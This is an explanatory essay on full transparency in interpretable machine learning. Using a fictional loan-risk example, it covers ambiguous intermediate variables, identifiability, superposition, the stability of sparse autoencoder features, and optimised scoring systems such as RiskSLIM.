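# Full transparency in interpretable models: how to avoid ambiguous intermediate variables

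## What full transparency means, and what an intermediate variable is

A predictive model is a procedure that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, how likely a patient is to have a stroke, or what object appears in a photograph. In machine learning, a computer fits the procedure to past cases instead of a person writing it by hand. Interpretable machine learning is the branch of the field that builds models people can follow. Full transparency, which is about the most one can ask of such a model, means that a reader who can see the whole model should be able to say what each quantity stands for and how those quantities lead to the prediction.

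Most of the difficulty in making a model transparent comes from intermediate variables, the numbers that many models compute from their inputs and then use to produce an answer. A reader may know these numbers to six decimal places and still have no idea what they measure.

### A loan-risk model written two ways

Suppose a lender wants to estimate whether an applicant will default on a loan, and knows three things: the number of late payments in the last two years, the share of the credit limit in use, and the age of the oldest account. These are the model's *inputs*. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training sets and then leaves alone, so that they are the same for every applicant. The *output* is the risk estimate. (All figures in the example are fictional.)

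One version of the model is a points table.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments | none: 0; one: 2; two or more: 4 |
| Credit limit in use | under 30%: 0; 30–70%: 1; over 70%: 3 |
| Oldest account | over 10 years: 0; 3–10 years: 1; under 3 years: 2 |

The lender adds the points and treats a total of 5 or more as high risk. An applicant with one late payment, 80% of their credit limit in use and a four-year-old account gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points. Anyone can see why this applicant is rated high risk. Credit use added the most points, and without the late payment the total would have been 4, which is below the cutoff.

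The other version is a small neural network. Write *m* for late payments, *u* for the share of the limit in use (0.8 for 80%) and *a* for account age in years:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 1.2m + 2u - 0.3a)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; 0.8m - 1.5u + 0.2a + 0.5)$$
$$\text{score} = 1.5h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$$

A fixed curve, the logistic function, then converts the score into a probability. For the same applicant, $h_1$ is 1.6, $h_2$ is 0.9, the score is 1.0 and the estimated risk is 73%. Engineers call $h_1$ and $h_2$ hidden units because they appear in neither the data nor the output. They are *intermediate variables*, quantities that the model computes from its inputs and uses to compute its output.

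A reader can check this arithmetic on a pocket calculator but cannot say what quantity the 1.6 measures. Somebody might call $h_1$ "financial strain", since it rises with late payments and credit use and falls with account age. But $h_2$ is hard to name in this way, because it rises with late payments and account age, falls with credit use, and lowers the estimated risk. A late payment therefore raises the estimate through $h_1$ and lowers it through $h_2$.

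For the applicant above, the upward effect of a late payment is larger than the downward effect. For a customer with no late payments, a tenth of the limit in use and a ten-year-old account, $h_1$ is zero and stays at zero after one late payment. But $h_2$ rises from 2.35 to 3.15, so the late payment *lowers* the estimated risk from about 5.5% to about 2.5%. Everything needed to discover this was on the page from the start, and a patient reader will discover it with two hidden units, but probably not with two thousand.

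One might object that the 2, the 3 and the 1 from the points table also stand between inputs and output. They do, and by the definition they are intermediate variables too. They cause no difficulty because each depends on one input, means exactly what its row heading says, and goes straight into a sum. What does the damage is an *ambiguous* intermediate variable, which has no stated meaning, or several meanings, or a name its values do not match. (Calling $h_1$ "strain" on the strength of three plus and minus signs risks that last fault.)

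*On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) repeats an example from a real model that represents words as lists of numbers. The dimension on which "pear" has its largest weight is also the one most strongly associated with "action", "records", "government" and "search", and nobody has a name for what it measures.

### Levels of transparency

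Lipton's workshop essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) is the usual starting point for sorting such cases. Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word, and distinguished three levels at which a model might be transparent.

A model as a whole has *simulatability* if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Both loan models are simulatable, but a person can carry out each step of the network correctly without understanding any of it, so simulatability is not enough for full transparency.

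*Decomposability* means that each part of the model (each input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. The points table meets this standard and the network fails it, at $h_2$ if not before, so this is the level of transparency that rules out ambiguous intermediate variables. Lipton warned against relying on it too heavily, though. A parameter can look self-explanatory and still change sign when another input is added. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

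His remaining level, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. We can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but we have no such guarantee in advance for deep networks.

Lipton concluded from this that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, which people who sort models by family tend to forget. If these models are large enough, a compact neural network may be easier to follow.

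In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) divided transparency differently. They needed terms for auditing a text-generating model that does part of its computation in vectors, so they distinguished *variable transparency*, whether people understand the intermediate states of a computation, from *algorithmic transparency*, whether those states let people reconstruct how the model arrived at its output.

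The split is also useful beyond language models. If somebody established that $h_1$ measures strain and $h_2$ measures experience with credit, the loan network would have variable transparency, but a reader would still need to know how strain and experience combine. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) makes the same point with a medical model. Someone could know that one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure without knowing whether the model adds the two, multiplies them or lets them interact.

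"Algorithmic transparency" can refer to training or to the route from input to output. From here on, it has the second meaning, from 2026, and "transparency of the training algorithm" refers to Lipton's level.

### A strict and a permissive reading

A designer needs something to apply, and an auditor something to check. There are two natural ways to state the demand.

On the *strict reading*, a model is fully transparent if no learned step takes a learned quantity as input. Only a final sum or a fixed rule combines the learned parts. The *permissive reading* allows intermediate variables if each has one stated meaning that someone can check.

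These are working definitions, as there is no agreed standard. Merry and colleagues found no formal criterion that a model's creator could demonstrate and a regulator verify. Their own proposal, which is close to the permissive reading, requires a claim about what each part of the model does and what each combination of parts does, with evidence for every claim. They offer it only as a sufficient test, so a model that fails may still be explainable. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) goes further and calls current research on interpretable AI ill-posed because it lacks a usable definition. One property it requires is that a user can correctly predict the model's outputs. On that property alone, the loan network would qualify as interpretable, since anyone with a calculator can predict its outputs.

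Four kinds of model illustrate how the two readings differ. A *decision tree* is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. An *additive model* sums learned functions, each of one input or a pair of inputs. A *concept bottleneck model* predicts named concepts, then predicts the output from those concepts. A *deep network* has many layers of hidden units.

| Model | Strict reading | Permissive reading |
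|---|---|---|
| Points table | passes | passes |
| Small decision tree | passes | passes |
| Additive model | passes | passes |
| Concept bottleneck model | fails | passes if each concept's values match its name |
| Deep network | fails | fails, unless somebody establishes a meaning for every hidden unit |

Two of these verdicts need defending. In a tree, each question reads a raw input, and each path to a prediction is a list of conditions joined by "and", which is a fixed rule. So one learned step does not feed another, even though the answer to one question decides which question comes next. The additive model is a harder case because some designers use a neural network with hidden units for each one-input function. Since a person can plot the whole function as a curve and read its output from the plot, it seems right to treat the curve as a single learned part and ignore the hidden units.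 I would not do the same for a function of five inputs, which nobody can plot.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, propose a similar rule. They build formulas from ordinary arithmetic and *shape functions*, which are learned functions of one variable that a person can plot. A formula counts as transparent if each arithmetic operation joins two parts that share no inputs, and if no shape function takes another's output directly as its argument. Every additive model with one-input functions qualifies. So does $s_1(x_4 \cdot s_2(x_2))$, which the strict reading would reject because one shape function acts on a product that contains another. They argue that a reader can understand the inner part first and work outward. They also observe that a deep network with standard smooth activations is technically a written-out formula, so having the formula does little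 to show that a model is transparent.

The permissive reading exists because some useful models break the strict one in a way that looks harmless. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to build an explainable model of loan default, and *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) presented a "two-layer additive risk model" in response. According to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the designers sorted the inputs by subject into ten subscales, each subscale produces its own risk estimate, and a second learned layer combines the ten estimates. The model has the form of a small neural network, but unlike $h_1$ and $h_2$, its hidden units each use one to four related inputs that a person chose in advance.

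The strict reading of full transparency hardly applies to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore recommend networks with understandable intermediate computations for images. For most tables of meaningful facts, they prefer a model whose full calculations a person can understand.

### Interpretable from the start, or explained afterwards

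A lender with an opaque network can also keep it and add a *post-hoc explanation*, which is an account of the model's predictions produced after training, often by fitting a second, simpler model to imitate the first. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the original model everywhere, it could replace that model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the person relying on it generally cannot tell which cases those are.

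For example, a simple imitation of the loan network, fitted mostly to applicants like the one with the four-year-old account, would show that late payments raise the risk. They do for those applicants, but not for the ten-year customer.

Matching predictions is not enough either, because an imitation can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot check the formula because it is secret.

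The argument is sound against second models presented as replacements for the first, but it does not cover everything people do after training. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that a program can use two neighbouring leaves of a decision tree to show an applicant which change would have reversed the decision. That explanation is produced after training, but it is still true because it comes from the model's own structure. Rudin's alternative also requires an interpretable model that predicts well enough. She thinks one usually exists for data with meaningful inputs, but that has to be measured.

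She also describes interpretability as a spectrum. At one end are fully transparent models, where people understand how all the variables jointly relate to each other. At the other are models with only a light constraint on their form, such as a rule that the output must rise when a certain input rises. Such a rule would stop the loan network from rewarding missed payments, but $h_1$ and $h_2$ would still have no names, and people still wouldn't know what the model computes.

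### Transparency and disclosure

"Transparency" also has the everyday meaning of openness, and much writing about AI uses it that way. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data practices in language models, classes models as transparent when their developers disclose the architecture and parameters. In that sense, the loan network became transparent as soon as its three equations were published, even though publishing them did not make the meaning of $h_2$ any clearer.

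The converse case is a model that only its owner can read in full. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) aims to build one. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, but they also want to keep their models secret, and honest reasons help a competitor who sends many queries and trains a copy on the replies. Zhong, Chen and Rudin worry that lenders who cannot protect a readable model will stay with an opaque one. They therefore propose withholding the full set of rules and the boundary between approval and refusal, and giving each refused applicant one faithful reason that reveals as little as possible about the model.

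Their method adds extra conditions to the reason an applicant is given. If the rule is "income under 5,000", a 19-year-old might be told "income under 5,000 and age 20 or less". The model would refuse everyone who fits that description, but the applicant learns nothing about how it treats older people. On three credit datasets, with up to 2,000 queries, the expanded reasons covered fewer of the refused cases than the original rules did. None of them fitted an applicant whom the model would have approved. Reasons from LIME, a popular post-hoc method, fitted such applicants at rates between 3% and 20%. As Zhong and colleagues concede, the method only delays an attacker, who with enough queries can build a copy of the model from its decisions alone.

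Describing this as "faithful" obscures how it could mislead the applicant. The 19-year-old could reasonably conclude that waiting two years would help, but under the actual rule it would not.

Under the strict reading, this rule set is fully transparent even though it is undisclosed. Disclosure still matters in practice because an applicant, unlike an auditor with access, can't check the rules and has to take somebody's word for them. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) counts access, released code and documentation among the requirements for fully understanding a model.

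### What the reader has to bring

A person may be able to see the whole model and still not understand it. Sokol and Vogt call transparency necessary but insufficient for comprehension, and their objection applies to both readings of the criterion.

A model is understandable to a particular audience, usually engineers or specialists with both technical and domain knowledge. For example, readers need to know what a credit limit is to understand the points table. Other people may need the same information in another form.

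A fully transparent model also needs inputs that people can understand. If the inputs to a short linear model are embeddings (lists of numbers produced by another network), its weights have no clear meaning. A developer can easily evade the strict reading, perhaps without intending to, by moving ambiguous variables into data preparation and calling them inputs. An auditor therefore has to check where the inputs came from before counting anything inside the model.

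A model can also be transparent in every part but too large to understand as a whole, as a huge decision tree is. Sokol and Vogt still consider such a tree useful because a reader can follow the single path that applies to one case, just as a reader of a long additive model can study a few of its terms. Either reader gets an accurate but partial understanding of the model.

Finally, the reader has to draw the right inference. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment by Bell and colleagues (2022) in which people were shown a drawing of a decision tree and asked to name the most important input. They tended to pick the one at the top, which is not necessarily correct. Nothing in the tree was hidden or ambiguous, and nobody could have predicted the mistake by inspecting the model without testing how people read it.

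## Finding a model's intermediate variables and judging which are ambiguous

To find the ambiguous intermediate variables in a model, an auditor needs a complete list of candidates and a way to judge each one. Anyone with the model's code can make the list mechanically. Judging the candidates takes longer, partly because a variable can look sensible even when infinitely many others would have produced the same predictions.

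### Listing the candidates

The auditor starts by drawing the computation as a graph, with a node for every quantity that varies from case to case and an arrow from each quantity to whatever the model computes from it. Any node that is the output of one learned step and an input to another belongs on the list of intermediate variables.

In the loan network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are on the list because training set both the weights that produce them and the weights, 1.5 and −1, that turn them into a score. The score is not on the list, because only the fixed logistic curve follows it. The points table has no variables on the list, since its points go straight into a sum. The two-layer credit model from FICO's challenge has ten, one for each subscale.

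An input produced by another model, such as an "affordability index", also belongs on the list of intermediate variables. For a large network, this list is too long to check by hand. Engels and colleagues deal with this in a language model by marking the nodes that people can already interpret and measuring the longest chain of computation that avoids them.

### Four questions for each variable

1. Can someone write down what it means in terms of the inputs? Lipton gives the example of a tree node that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A variable fails if the only description anyone can offer is its formula, or a name that does not help a reader guess its value for a new case.
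2. Is it unique? It fails if somebody can swap it for a different variable, adjust the later weights, and get the same prediction for every possible input.
3. Does it survive retraining? Training usually starts from random numbers, which a *seed* determines. The variable fails if a run with another seed predicts equally well but contains nothing that matches it.
4. Does it respond to one thing only? It fails if unrelated kinds of cases produce the same value. Using several inputs is fine. Body mass index combines height and weight, but it still measures one thing.

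Retraining a model is not a reliable test of whether its intermediate variables are unique. A variable that isn't unique may still appear in every run because the training procedure favours it. Training may also seldom reach the best set of variables, even when there is only one.

### Same predictions from different variables

Suppose that a model has no nonlinear steps. It computes some latents (a common name for intermediate variables that nobody observes) as $z = Ax$, and then an output $y = wz$, where $A$ is a matrix of learned weights and $w$ is a row of them. Take any invertible matrix $R$, meaning one whose effect another matrix, $R^{-1}$, undoes. Replace the latents by $Rz$ and the weights by $wR^{-1}$. Then

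$$(wR^{-1})(Rz) = wz = y,$$

so every prediction stays the same. There are infinitely many such matrices, and no amount of data can favour one over another.

For example, let $x_1$ be an applicant's late card payments and $x_2$ their late phone bills, and consider someone with two of the former and one of the latter, so $x = (2, 1)$. One model computes

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 = 3, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2 = 1, \qquad y = 2z_1 + z_2 = 7.$$

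A reader would probably call $z_1$ "total lateness" and $z_2$ "excess of card over phone lateness", and report that the total has twice the weight of the excess. But if $R$ is the inverse of $A$, the latents become $(x_1, x_2) = (2, 1)$, the weights become $(3, 1)$, and the output is still $3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 7$. Now neither latent represents total lateness, and a late card payment counts three times as much as a late phone bill. Both descriptions are accurate because they describe the same function.

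$R$ may also only rescale a latent or flip its sign. Multiplying $z_1$ by ten gives a value of 30 with a weight of 0.2, and flipping its sign gives a value of −3 with a weight of −2. A latent's size and direction therefore have no meaning until somebody fixes its scale.

Fortunately, the auditor can simply remove linear latents. Multiplying out gives

$$y = 2(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2,$$

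with nothing lost. As long as the two inputs vary separately in the data, 3 and 1 are the only weights that work. Any stack of linear layers collapses in this way, so it makes sense to multiply out whatever one can before asking the four questions.

### What a nonlinearity changes

A nonlinear step between the layers prevents the multiplication. If the model sets negative latents to zero, as the loan network does, then $y = 2\max(0, z_1) + \max(0, z_2)$. The applicant above still gets 7, but someone with one late card payment and two late phone bills has $z = (3, -1)$ and gets 6, where the formula $3x_1 + x_2$ would give 5. Whenever late phone bills outnumber late card payments, the model computes $2x_1 + 2x_2$, so no single pair of weights covers both situations.

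The same step also rules out most choices of $R$, since rotating the latents and then setting the negative ones to zero gives a different result from doing it in the other order. So the nonlinearity makes hidden units harder to remove but less arbitrary. However, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that such a network still computes the same function if one reorders its hidden units, or scales a unit's input up and its output down by the same factor. In the loan network, doubling the coefficients inside $h_1$ and halving the 1.5 outside it changes the applicant's $h_1$ from 1.6 to 3.2 but leaves the risk at 73%.

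In a small network, the auditor can still multiply out one region at a time. Where both hidden units are positive, the loan network's score is

$$m + 4.5u - 0.65a - 1,$$

and where $h_1$ is zero and $h_2$ is positive it is

$$-0.8m + 1.5u - 0.2a - 1.$$

The weight on late payments changes from +1 to −0.8, which is why a missed payment lowered the ten-year customer's risk. This fault is easy to see when written this way, but the number of regions grows quickly with the number of hidden units. Two hidden units can divide the applicants into four regions, and twenty units with three inputs can make 1,351.

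Gaps in the data can bring the ambiguity back. If both units were positive for every applicant in the training data, a network with $g_1 = \max(0, m + 4.5u)$, $g_2 = \max(0, 0.65a)$ and a score of $g_1 - g_2 - 1$ would fit those applicants exactly as well, and training with another seed might well produce it. Its units also have reasonable meanings (borrowing behaviour and length of history). But the two networks would give the ten-year customer very different risks, 5.5% under one and below 0.1% under the other. An auditor who asks about retraining should therefore also ask which cases the training data left out.

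### Factor rotation and the disentanglement theorem

Psychologists faced this problem long before neural networks. Factor analysis explains people's scores on many tests by a few unobserved factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. Rotating the factors and adjusting the *loadings* that connect them to the tests doesn't change the fit, so analysts can't tell from the data whether the two abilities are "verbal" and "spatial" or "general ability" and "more verbal than spatial". They choose by convention, usually preferring a rotation in which each test has few large loadings.

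Even after they have chosen, the test scores do not determine any one person's values on the factors, a problem called *factor indeterminacy*. A one-factor analysis of five tests describes each person with six unseen numbers (the factor and a leftover for each test) but has only five observed scores to determine them.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1994 result on *independent component analysis*, which showed that hidden sources can be recovered if they are statistically independent, do not follow a normal distribution, and mix linearly. The distribution matters because two independent normal sources, plotted against each other, form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Two uniform sources form a square, which visibly becomes a diamond when turned by 45 degrees.

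This solution fails if the mixing can be nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues' theorem concerns *disentangled* representations, in which changing one underlying factor changes one learned variable. If $z$ has two or more independent factors, so that its density is $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, then infinitely many invertible functions $f$ give $f(z)$ exactly the same distribution as $z$ while making every component of $f(z)$ depend on every component of $z$.

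We can build such a function by converting each factor to its percentile and each percentile to the matching value of a normal distribution, which makes the cloud round. We then rotate the cloud and convert everything back. A second process can generate exactly the same data from these scrambled factors. A learner trained only on the data can't distinguish the two processes, so whatever variables it finds will be entangled with the factors of at least one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that infinite data would not help.

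The theorem assumes that the factors are independent (though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without this), that the learner never observes them, and that there is no restriction on how they generate the data. The last assumption limits how far the theorem applies to real data. Real images and loan records come from particular processes, and a training method may happen to suit their structure, as both papers acknowledge.

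To see whether this happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how disentangled the results were. Method and tuning strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without access to the true factors. The settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59% of the time.

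A risk model has labels, since the lender knows who defaulted, but they determine only the output. In the example with card payments and phone bills, $y$ was 7 in both versions, so knowing the right answer didn't help us choose between the latents.

Something else has to fix the variables, and each option has a price:

- Time-ordered data can make nonlinear sources identifiable, according to work that Locatello and colleagues cite, but a lender with one snapshot per applicant has no time order to use.
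- Groups of cases known to share a factor also help, and somebody has to know the groups.
- A learner may be able to interact with whatever produces the data, as a robot can move an object but a lender cannot age an account.
- People can label the intermediate variables directly, which costs the most work and leaves the least to chance.

Another option is to assume that only a few factors are active in any one case. Most current work on the internals of language models depends on this assumption.

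### Units that respond to several unrelated things

A *polysemantic* unit responds in unrelated contexts, like the word dimension in the previous section that was high for both "pear" and "government". Such a unit fails the test of responding to one thing, even if it is unique and reappears in every run.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that partly overlaps with the others. Suppose that two units have to represent three features of a text: whether it is French, whether it is legal and whether it contains code. Place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

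$$\text{French} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{legal} = (-0.5, 0.87), \qquad \text{code} = (-0.5, -0.87).$$

For a text that is only French, the units have values (1, 0). We recover each feature by taking the dot product of these values with the feature's direction. This gives 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two features, and setting negative numbers to zero leaves exactly the right answer. But the individual units are hard to interpret, because a value of −0.5 on the first unit could come from a contract or a computer program.

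The scheme works only if features rarely occur together. A French contract gives the units values of (0.5, 0.87), and both features are recovered at half strength. A French contract that contains code gives (0, 0), so none of the three features is recovered.

If real networks use superposition, it makes sense to audit directions rather than units. The most popular tool for finding these directions is the *sparse autoencoder*. Its encoder turns the network's internal vector into a long list of feature strengths, with only a few dozen above zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the corresponding directions from a learned dictionary. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close to the original as possible. Many researchers hoped that the resulting dictionary would be the network's real list of features.

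### Whether sparse autoencoders find a unique set of features

Autoencoders trained with different random seeds mostly learn different features, though they share a sizable minority. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of at least 0.7 each time. The shared portion was 30% on the language model Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, and 42% on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

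Later figures vary widely, but a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that often fewer than half of the features persist. The size of the dictionary seems to be a large part of the difference. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of features had a match in another run when the dictionary held 512, 87% when it held 4,096 and 55% when it held 32,768. The number of features allowed per case matters too. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64% of the features on a small model recurred in both of two other runs when 64 could be active at once, and about 3% when 256 could. (At 256, most of the dictionary had practically stopped firing, but even among the features that still fired only about 16% recurred.)

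Changing the dictionary's size also changes what counts as a feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first and found that many features of the large dictionary were combinations of features from a smaller one. They also found that small dictionaries are incomplete, so there is no obviously correct size.

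Researchers disagree about why some features don't return in other training runs. Paulo and Belrose blame the training objective, which has many local optima where a run can settle. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, think much of the instability comes from the rotation problem. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that 52% of features returned in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% returned in at most 5%. But the unstable features of one run, taken together, covered nearly the same region of the vector space as those of another. The runs divided that region into different features, just as "total" and "excess" divide up the same information as "card" and "phone".

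To check whether rotation could produce this pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, and the 20 about a quarter of the time. This shows that rotation is enough to produce the pattern. The researchers do not claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model, and both explanations could easily be true at once.

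In GPT-2, more training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off near 8%, even after ten billion tokens (pieces of text). An older design, which penalises the total strength of the features instead of capping their number, had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it rebuilt the network's vectors less accurately.

Accurate reconstruction is also not good evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the model Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens were nearly enough to match the large run's reconstruction, but only 2% of the features closely matched those of the large run. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that the features converge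 as data grows, but they must assume identifiability separately because data alone does not guarantee it.

A convincing description is not good evidence either. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted well where it would fire, but its closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score highly, while the share of stable features fell sharply. So an auditor who checks only whether a feature has a plausible meaning may approve features from a network that has learned nothing.

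Even with a perfectly stable dictionary, the choice of features to describe an input can be ambiguous. If the dictionary has separate features for French text, legal text and French legal text, an encoder can describe a French contract with the first two or with the third alone. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate but activate different features for the same inputs.

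They also prove that the ambiguity nearly disappears when the reconstruction error is low, features that occur in the same case or in any two cases point in nearly perpendicular directions, no two features always occur together, and the features' strengths vary enough. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reviews other similar results, one of which requires extreme sparsity.

Nelson and colleagues then changed the autoencoder to suit their theory and measured how far two runs agreed about which features were active. On one artificial dataset, agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement. On Pythia 160M, it rose from 0.40 to 0.63 with the simplest change, which allowed negative strengths, but was only 0.38 with all the changes together. They suspect that training fails to find the good solution. Identifiability in theory has not yet led to identifiability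 in a real language model.

An auditor therefore has to judge each feature separately. One way is to train several autoencoders, record how often each feature recurs, and rely only on those that nearly always do. This takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues used a classifier to predict from a single run which features would recur. Given one feature that recurred and one that did not, the classifier ranked the recurring one higher about 87% of the time.

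### The loan network, audited

The loan network is small enough to answer most of the questions with a pencil. It helps to take out a common factor from each hidden unit so that account age, in years, has a weight of 1:

$$h_1 = 0.3\,\max(0,\; 4m + 6.7u - a)$$
$$h_2 = 0.2\,\max(0,\; 4m - 7.5u + a + 2.5)$$

This gives $h_1$ a better meaning than "strain". It measures how many more years of account history the applicant would need to offset their late payments and credit use, with each late payment adding four years to that number. In $h_2$, a late payment has the same effect as four *extra* years of history, and it is hard to think of anything a lender might want to measure that behaves this way.

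| Question | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone write down its meaning? | Yes: missing years of account history, times 0.3 | No: only the formula |
| Is it unique? | Not in scale; stating it in years fixes that | Not in scale; choosing a unit does not supply a meaning |
| Does it survive retraining? | Unknown until someone retrains; doubtful if both units were positive throughout the training data | Unknown, with the same doubt |
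| Does it respond to one thing only? | Yes, if the lender accepts four years per late payment as a fair exchange | No: one late payment, 80% use and a four-year account give 0.9, and so do no late payments, 40% use and a five-year account |
| Result | Provisional pass, pending retraining | Ambiguous |

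## Fitting a model that has no intermediate variables

The audit of the loan network did not find a meaning for $h_2$. Before trying to assign one, it makes sense to check whether a model without such a variable predicts well enough. For tabular data with meaningful features, the main candidates are scoring systems, small trees and rule lists, and additive models, all of which are fully transparent in the strict sense.

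These forms are old, and for most of their history experts wrote the models by hand or quick algorithms produced passable ones. When a model predicted badly, nobody could tell whether the problem was the form or that particular model. Newer methods search for the best model of a given form, and some can prove they have found it.

### Scoring systems

The lender's points table is a scoring system. Doctors use many such systems, including CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A panel of experts chose the items and the points.

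Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, showed how a computer can choose both from data. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) \;+\; C_0 \times (\text{number of items with non-zero points}).$$

Here $s_i$ is the total score of case $i$, including a constant, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The sum on the left is the *logistic loss*, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the actual outcome. The term on the right adds a fixed penalty, $C_0$, for every item in the table. The points must be small whole numbers, for example from −5 to 5. A total score of $s$ corresponds to a risk of $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

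From 961 mammogram records, RiskSLIM produced this score for the risk of breast cancer:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 1 |
| Oval shape | −1 |
| Obscured margin | −1 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −2 |

| Total | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| −1 | 26.9% |
| −2 | 11.9% |
| −3 | 4.7% |

A 65-year-old patient with an irregular mass whose margin is obscured has a total of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so her risk is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73.1%. At 55 she would have had a total of 0 and a risk of 50%. Each point multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7, whatever the patient's other findings. The percentages apply only to patients like those in the data. "Irregular" is a radiologist's judgement, so any vagueness in that word makes the model's input vague too.

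Rounding the decimal weights of an ordinary logistic regression to get such a table can remove useful items. Three weights of 0.4 all round to zero, even though a patient with all three findings has 3.3 times the odds of a patient with none. When Ustun and Rudin tried rounding on data about telemarketing calls, it removed every item and left a model that predicted 11.9% for everyone. Since 11.3% of the clients had said yes, this useless model matched the average outcome in the training data more closely than any other model they tried.

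Practitioners often scale up all the weights before rounding so that small ones don't round to zero. This keeps the ranking of cases roughly intact but distorts the predicted risks. If we doubled every point in the mammogram score, the 65-year-old's predicted risk would rise from 73% to 88% without any new evidence about her. Ustun and Rudin found the same problem in data on released prisoners. With scaled-up weights, a prisoner who was later rearrested had a 0.692 chance of outscoring one who wasn't, nearly the same as RiskSLIM's 0.699. But the predicted risks were off by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for RiskSLIM.

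RiskSLIM avoids rounding by searching the whole-number tables directly. With 14 possible items and eleven values for each, there are about 380 trillion tables, so it can't try them all. Instead, it divides the tables into groups and computes, for each group, a value of the objective that no table in the group can beat. If a table it has already found beats that value, it discards the group.

The bounds rely on the logistic loss being shaped like a bowl. A plane that touches the bowl at one point never rises above it anywhere else, so a collection of such planes gives an underestimate of the loss that is quick to compute. Whenever the search reaches a promising whole-number table, it adds another plane there to improve the underestimate.

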